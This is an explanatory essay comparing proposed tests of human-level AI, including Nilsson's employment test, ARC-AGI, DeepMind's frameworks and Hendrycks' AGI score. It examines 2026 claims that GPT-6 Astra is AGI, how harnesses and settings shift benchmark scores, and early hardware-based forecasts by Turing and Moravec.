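Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed such a test in 2005, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length. To pass his "employment test", AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs, including paralegal, proofreader, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. They came from a list of more than 1,500, according to the slides of his lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). He expected some colleagues to object that machines would never do all of these jobs, even though humans do them, and his reply was: "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

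No single human does all the jobs covered by the employment test, which compares a machine with the whole workforce. MIRI ranked this test as harder than making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree, and suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It conceded that this is a bit unfair, because probably nobody could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them with a lifetime to train for each, and a machine with general intelligence, a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train much faster.

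Nilsson later relaxed the wording so that machines need only be able to automate the jobs, whether or not employers use them, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. This brings the test close to the surveys' full automation of labour. The main difference is that the surveys require machines to work better and more cheaply than people, while Nilsson requires only acceptable work at any price.

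The fraction of jobs a system can do depends on how testers count jobs. At least eight of the 22 jobs need hands, among them dishwasher, home health aide and hand packer, so a system without a body could score at most 14 of the 22, or 64%, however intelligent it was. Counting job titles also gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous, so counting workers instead would give the same system a different score.

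Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns of another problem with exams, which is that they rely on the assumption that everyone who takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. A law exam doesn't check whether candidates will remember their client's name the next morning, because people who can pass the exam can do that too, but an examiner can't assume this of a machine. Davis adds that human-level ability may be irrelevant to a machine's usefulness, since a new technology often transforms a process instead of taking over a person's part in it.

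A perfect score on the employment test would not prove generality, because fifteen hundred programs, each built for one job, could pass it between them although none could learn another job. Researchers have also mistaken success at a single task for a sign of general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and in 1976 Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. MIRI might once have taken a driverless car as a sign of AGI, but Google's early cars relied on precise maps that the company had already made of almost every road, so people had done much of the hard work in advance.

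### Learning

The AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this objection. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the new tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill by itself proves little, because a developer can produce a lot of it with enough training data. Chollet also thinks that general AI should be compared with people, and that a fair comparison requires similar priors on both sides.

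Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. A single rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks rely only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects stay in one piece.

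People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a study in which 316 participants made more than 1,700 attempts at ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation tasks.

AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, after which the best models came close to full marks. Practice may explain part of this improvement, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which Chollet co-wrote. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions would cover most kinds of puzzle the test can contain. The foundation found a sign of such practice in Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's number code for colours while solving a task, although the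 prompt didn't include the code or name the test. A score gained through such practice doesn't meet Chollet's condition that a test must control for experience.

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation keeps 110 games private and made them different from the 25 public ones so that practice on the public games would help less.

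The score depends on how many actions the machine takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. With a baseline of 10, a machine that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

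The squared formula makes sense if intelligence means efficiency, but a low score does not show forecasters whether a system fails at the games or solves them with too many actions. A machine that finished every level of every game in twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%, while one that matched the baseline on the first three levels of each game but never finished the fourth would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Official runs also stop a machine that uses five times as many actions as the median human, and by then a solved level is worth only about 4%.

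To set the human standard, ten members of the public try each game. The foundation considers a game for inclusion only if at least two of them solve all of it. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and uses someone near the middle, such as the third of five, as the standard. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. That figure describes a group of people, like Nilsson's workforce, and does not mean that a typical person could solve every game.

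Passing would show that a machine can work out an unfamiliar game as efficiently as capable members of the public, but not that it remembers anything a week later, since a game lasts about twenty minutes at most. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that "skill acquisition" in ARC means inferring a rule within one task, not continual learning. The paper also questions whether a model that produces the right grid has acquired a skill at all, since it might fail to apply the same rule in closely related cases.

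### Breadth and depth

ARC deliberately leaves out language and knowledge of the world. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", first published in 2023, covers far more. In it, Morris and colleagues grade a system by its performance and by its generality, meaning whether it reaches that performance on one kind of task or on most non-physical tasks. An "emerging" system is at least equal to an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT as emerging and general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman and narrow.

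Each task compares the machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means literate adults who are fluent in English. A competent AGI must therefore match the median translator at translation and the median accountant at accounting, and do as well at most other mental work. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits many earlier definitions of AGI, yet a machine that reached it would already have a wider range of skills than any human.

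They did not build a test. They left open which tasks it should include, whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, and what share a system has to pass, though they expected that share to be very high and probably below 100%. A tester can show that a system is not an AGI by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. No finite list of tasks can prove that a system is an AGI, so they wanted testers to keep adding tasks until any remaining failures were too odd to matter in practice.

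In DeepMind's more specific cognitive framework of March 2026, Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. The test-takers would face many tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished so that models cannot have trained on them.

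Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma, as the human standard. They set the education requirement because real situations demand knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling. The people would work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. This standard is much lower than the one in the Levels of AGI. A system that writes better than 60% of these adults may still write worse than most professional writers.

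The system's result for each faculty is the percentage of people in the sample that it outperforms. Test marks have no natural units, but percentiles can be compared across faculties because the 60th percentile means the same thing in memory as in reasoning. However, percentiles cannot show how far ahead a machine is once it has beaten everyone. Testers also have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty, so they still have to choose weights within each faculty.

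Burnell and colleagues report the ten results as a cognitive profile rather than a total. A high total could hide a serious weakness in a single faculty, which would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do. They describe one system that is below the human median in at least one faculty, a second that is above it in all ten, and a third that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten.

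Few people are likely to be above the median in all ten faculties. Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in eleven. On either assumption, most humans would fail this test of human equivalence. On the second assumption, a machine just above every median would beat only one person in eleven in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above every median matches at least half of the sample, which is true in each faculty taken separately but not across all ten at once.

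The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were still largely missing in March 2026. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has established how well the faculties predict performance in real work, so even a perfect profile would not show that a machine could do a given job.

### A score out of 100

An earlier framework, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), does produce scores for real systems. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The paper's 33 authors include both Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks that Marcus often criticises.

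The framework adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as mentally rotating a shape, below those. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it to some degree. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad parts, each worth 10% of the total, and split them into narrower tasks.

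| Part (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Inferring rules from examples or feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, most images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Invented facts (4 points), fluency (2) |
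| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, half of perception, some generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and sums |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Sight and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero, account for ten of the 30 points between the two models. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which a system needs in order to recall the name of someone introduced yesterday or apply a format agreed on earlier in the week. No system can score more than 90% without that ability.

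Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. The totals change substantially under two alternatives. The first gives 20% each to the four parts that matter most in office work (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning) and divides the remaining 20% equally among the other six. GPT-5 then gets 72 points from the first four parts and 7 from the rest. The second gives 40% to memory storage and divides the remaining 60% equally among the other parts. The last column extends a straight line through the scores of the two models, which came out about 29 months apart.

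| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Straight line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% | Early 2029 |
| Office work | 39% | 79% | Late 2026 |
| Memory storage | 18% | 38% | Early 2033 |

The same test results thus give dates more than six years apart. None of the dates is credible, because memory storage scored zero both times and these figures do not indicate when it will reach ten. However, changing the weights does not change the target, because as long as every part has some weight, a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in all of them. The framework therefore sets a definite target but does not reliably measure how far a system is from reaching it.

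Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the profile of scores as well as the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. Taken literally, this comparison implies that the overall score should be the lowest of the ten scores, which would be zero for both models.

The standard is a well-educated adult, but neither total comes from comparing the system with a sample of adults who took the same tests. A score of 100% means mastering every part, which many people with degrees might not do. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks for lacking robust human comparisons. Grading also takes judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, and anyone may assess a system by hand, so two graders can reach different totals.

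The theory describes which abilities go together in people, but they need not go together in a machine. GPT-5, for example, scored ten for reading and writing and zero for storing memories. This is a good reason to test each ability separately, as the framework does. However, the list could still omit an ability that psychologists never needed to test because no healthy adult lacks it.

The score does not cover physical skills or the specialised knowledge that many jobs require, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict automation. They use another term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and at lower cost than people.

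### Tools, software and cost

Developers usually give language models search engines, files for notes and a "harness", the software that passes information to the model and carries out its decisions. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers who had studied a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way.

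The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that a score achieved with a harness built for the test mostly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness. Its official ranking therefore gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. This rule suits a test of learning but is hard to enforce, because a company can run tools on its own servers, out of the testers' sight. What counts as model rather than harness also changes. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

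Hendrycks and colleagues are similarly strict. They call some uses of tools "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store memories can reread a long record of past work each time, and one that tends to invent facts can search for the correct ones. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient, fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

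Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and people use the system as a whole. They acknowledge that, by this standard, a person would count as more intelligent with a calculator than without one. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They say the human participants should at least get the same tools. Morris and colleagues would decide case by case. For example, to judge whether a driverless car is safe enough, one might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids.

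The right rule depends on what the forecast is about. If it concerns jobs, testers should compare the system an employer can buy with a worker who has a computer and a notebook. If a general note-keeping tool lets the system reliably apply last week's instructions, the employer has little reason to care that the notes are stored outside the model. If the forecast concerns the ability to learn, testers should exclude software that people wrote for the particular task, because those people did part of the learning. The choice of rule also affects scores. Memory storage and invented facts account for 14 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, and notes and search could recover some of those 14.

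Most of these tests ignore cost. Nilsson required only that the work be acceptable, and the Levels of AGI classify systems by what they could do, whether or not anyone would pay for it. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed as one of their ten parts, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, so a model loses no points for thinking longer, but the foundation publishes the cost of each run next to the score.

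*ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of running an advanced reasoning model on the full set of games at tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000, each of the 135 games would cost about $150, while a person who earns $30 an hour and takes twenty minutes per game would cost $10. If a model played as well as that person at fifteen times the cost, and its price then fell by 30% a year (Wiblin's estimate for compute), it would pass the test about seven and a half years before it became as cheap as the person.

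## Do today's AI systems pass the proposed tests?

Today's AI systems pass some of the proposed tests, fail others and have never taken many of the rest. They can pass for people in typed conversation, learn unfamiliar games and solve long-standing problems in mathematics. But by Gary Marcus's count, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do only one or two of the ten tasks that he and a colleague proposed as a test of generality. In 2026, people who had seen largely the same results disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

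### The argument that AGI is already here

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal Nature that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They started from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They concede, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

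Chen and colleagues' main argument is that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so it is only fair to judge machines in the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues concluded that language models had reached the first two tiers. In a Turing test in March 2025, for example, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

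Much of the essay is about what general intelligence does not require. It does not require a body, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. It does not require goals of one's own, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. It also does not require fast learning, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

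The reply about chess works only for skills that a system already has. An employer who gave both players a new job would soon notice the difference, and Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. Daniel Story, a reader commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out a problem with the reply about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it an "anthropocentric bias" to include what humans do with their bodies.

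### The reply

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus use a stricter definition in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply in Nature. They think AGI has always meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that later definitions based on benchmark scores or economically useful work weakened the term. The history doesn't support their claim about work, since Gubrud's 1997 paper, the first to use the term, already defined AGI partly by its ability to replace human intelligence in industry and war.

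Test results can mislead. The chatbot Eugene Goostman passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges, and companies can train models on questions that closely resemble those in a benchmark. In an experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently.

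Models differ greatly in how often they guess, instead of declining to answer, when they cannot answer a question correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Overconfidence is therefore common in language models but avoidable.

The economic part of the reply is weaker. It relies on job-task studies from 2023, when models were far less capable, and on an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That estimate depends on how businesses use AI as well as on what AI can do.

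Quattrociocchi and colleagues also reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they have never seen, but this does not show that they reason flexibly. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more extreme version of the argument in a comment on Daily Nous. In principle, a large enough look-up table could give a good answer to anything a tester typed, yet nobody would call the table intelligent.

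If such a table did all of a company's work, the company would have no reason to care whether it was intelligent. A forecaster still has reason to care how a system produces its answers, because nobody can test it on every task. Testers try a sample of tasks and assume that the results carry over to the rest. Among people they often do, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that in AI, skill at one kind of problem is a poor guide to skill at similar ones. Researchers at Apple, for instance, added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, in one case that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Experiments can show whether newer models share this weakness, but they can't settle what "AGI" ought to mean.

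### Brockman and Huang

Executives took up the claim in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. "For me personally, I do think we're there," Greg Brockman told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, though he left others to decide. Besides the definition in its charter, OpenAI has described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans that meant and what the systems were smarter at.

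Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment but now thinks it has come in bits and pieces. He suggested that the ability to operate ordinary software could mark the start of the AGI era. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the important question is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system stores its memories in the model itself or in a written scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored GPT-5 at zero on memory storage, would count the scratchpad as a workaround.

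Huang's announcement three days after the release did not define AGI, so nobody can check his claim. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This financial interest does not make his claim false. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

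A year before Astra, the consultancy Forrester published criteria that defined AGI by three abilities: learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, its analysts judge that Astra has reached "competent" AGI, the lowest of their four stages. Astra wrote its own software libraries to solve unfamiliar games, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended, and the analysts rate AI's collaboration as unreliable.

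Setting criteria in advance is good practice because it makes them harder to change afterwards. Yet Forrester's requirement for a "competent" AGI is modest for something called general intelligence, since the system has to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision.

### How does Astra do on the proposed tests?

The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests of AGI proposed since 1950. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that there is no generally accepted test. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is an AGI. Its review separates Astra's own results from those of earlier models, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable evidence.

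Astra did best on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, and on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of research-level mathematics on which OpenAI reports a score of 97.6%. It did less well on practical computer work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, it scored 57.2% with tools. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 74.2% on that exam. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark for AGI, so it would be arbitrary to call any of these scores a pass or a failure.

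Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra fails because it can do only one or two. Forrester's analysts object that several of the tasks seem to require superintelligence rather than AGI.

The society relies on results from earlier GPT models for two older tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers built highly capable language models without understanding why they succeeded. A language model might therefore pass partly because its designers understand it so poorly.

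Some of the other tests on the list, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, need a body. Without a robot, Astra could do at most 14 of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs. The society found that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. These gaps leave the claim that Astra is general without support, though they do not show that it lacks the untested abilities.

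The review also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it.

### Why did Astra score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

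In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation describes testing the model with two different pieces of software. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. OpenAI's adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed the record of a long game instead of dropping parts of it.

In July, OpenAI had seen how much this mattered when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The record still contained Sol's recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves,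 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Astra's results on the foundation's non-public games show the same effect. Testers can set how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives the scores for four of the six settings, with the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
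|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard set-up, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. So most of what Astra lacked in the standard set-up was a good record of what it had already done and worked out. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage without the adapter. But a person playing the games remembers earlier thoughts, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing how well people and machines learn a game.

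Both of Astra's scores may be above the human average. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records of people playing the public games that the average tester scored 48%, though the comparison is imperfect because Astra's scores come from other games. Comparing 62.7% with the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games can be misleading, because that statement is true of people as a group. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

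Astra cost much more than a human tester, however. Even averaged over all 110 private games, the run that scored 99.9% cost $171 per game, while a human tester received about $18 for attempting and completing one. Astra passes the test on skill but would fail if the standard included cost.

Another piece of software, Strands, brought a similar improvement to a different model. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with this set-up, compared with 30.16% in the official results. If two models can both get nearly full marks with suitable software, the difference between their official scores is a poor guide to which could do more for a customer.

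A score therefore measures a model together with its software, settings and budget. Forecasters who plot scores over time need to keep that set-up the same. In the standard set-up, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. TNW admits that its own coverage had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a difference that reflects the new software as well as the new model.

Even published scores can change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a mathematics score of 87.8%, and that OpenAI lowered it to 78% within three hours and later raised it to 83%. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal.

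### How uneven are the best systems?

TNW also reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of tests run by Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra could thus be a huge advance at unfamiliar games but no better than its predecessor by one reasonable average of test results.

Mathematics is one of AI's strongest subjects. The Yale Review notes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they have since been used in research. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. GPT-6 Astra then helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

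Very few people could have solved that conjecture. But Sol needed OpenAI's preferred settings to score 38.3% on the public puzzle games, and that was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester. Astra came out five weeks after OpenAI published these figures and did far better, so a profile of strengths and weaknesses can go out of date quickly.

Language models can also fail at easy questions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The Yale Review reports that a model may answer a question perfectly but struggle with a rewording that means the same to a person. Most benchmarks record only how many questions a model gets right, so they miss this inconsistency.

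A model with a high score can still be inconsistent if it makes occasional random errors. If it is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time. People make mistakes too, so this figure would show a gap between the model and people only if people had to meet the same requirement. Small error rates still matter in long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it will complete the whole task only about 54% of the time.

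Performance on practical work is uneven too. Astra's total on the Artificial Analysis index was unchanged, but TNW lists gains in some areas and losses in others. Astra invented answers less often on a knowledge test, where its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. It also gained about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work tasks, which by the Elo formula means it would beat the older model in about 61% of comparisons. It lost roughly as many points on a test that weights tasks by their economic value, and it did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long texts.

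Two models with the same total can therefore be worth very different amounts to an employer. A bank might have preferred the older model for its help desk, while a firm that needed long reports might have preferred Astra. This supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' warning that benchmark scores are a limited guide to general ability.

### Is human-equivalent AI still a coherent target?

These results are hard to reconcile with a single human level that AI has either reached or not reached. A model that can settle an old conjecture but does worse than the average person at puzzle games is not simply above or below human level, and an average of the two results would not describe its ability at either task. Ben Goertzel, one of the early AGI researchers who expected machines to pass human level one day, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Brockman's remark that AGI came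 in bits and pieces fits Goertzel's view better than the idea that AGI arrives all at once.

The stricter target, a machine at least as good as a given person at every task on a given list, holds up well against the evidence. Researchers can check it, and a single task at which the machine does worse than the person shows that it has not met the target. In July 2026, for example, Sol did not meet it for any list that included the public ARC-AGI-3 games when compared with anyone who played them as well as the average tester. Chen and colleagues could accept that result without giving up their conclusion, because they require only "almost all" cognitive tasks and do not say how many exceptions they allow. Much of their disagreement with Quattrociocchi and colleagues would remain even if both sides agreed on every score.

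For forecasting, the choice of test can matter as much as the rate of progress. Someone who adopted ARC-AGI-3 as the test of human equivalence in the spring of 2026 could have said in September that AI had reached it. Someone who chose the ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage could not yet have said so, nor could someone who chose Nilsson's list of jobs, which also requires better robots.

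## Can the date be worked out from the brain's speed and storage?

The brain's speed and storage alone cannot give a date for human-equivalent AI. Forecasters use them to estimate how much hardware might be enough, then use price trends to estimate when people could afford it. Some of these forecasts were about right on hardware. But by most estimates of the brain's speed, computers as fast as a brain existed by 2020, and nobody had the software to make them match a person. The estimates also differ by factors of ten thousand or more, which moves the date by decades.

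### Turing's sixty programmers

Turing's forecast for the imitation game, a typed conversation in which a machine tries to pass for a person, began with storage. In 1950, estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favored the lower estimates and believed that higher thinking used only a small fraction of this capacity, while most of the rest held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the game well, at least against a blind opponent. This was half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and a hundred times the 10⁷ bits that engineers could already build. Speed seemed sufficient, because the computer parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells.

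The remaining task was the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was thrown away. His arithmetic is correct, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹, but the fifty years depends on his assumption of sixty programmers. By the same calculation, 600 programmers would need five years.

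Turing wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that the education would take about as much work as educating a child. He compared the search for a good child program to evolution, but thought an experimenter could speed it up by judging the results. He had no estimate of how many attempts the search would take.

By 2000 an ordinary personal computer could store 10⁹ bits, as forecast. Software that could pass for a human came about 25 years later than forecast, when GPT-4.5 did so in 2025.

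### Scaling up from the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with speed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with computer programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would match the retina at

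1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The multiplier for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is rough. Moravec described the retina as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, which makes its volume at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is then at least 30,000 times as large. Elsewhere he compared weights and got 75,000. The difference hardly affects the date, because two doublings of hardware speed more than make up a factor of three.

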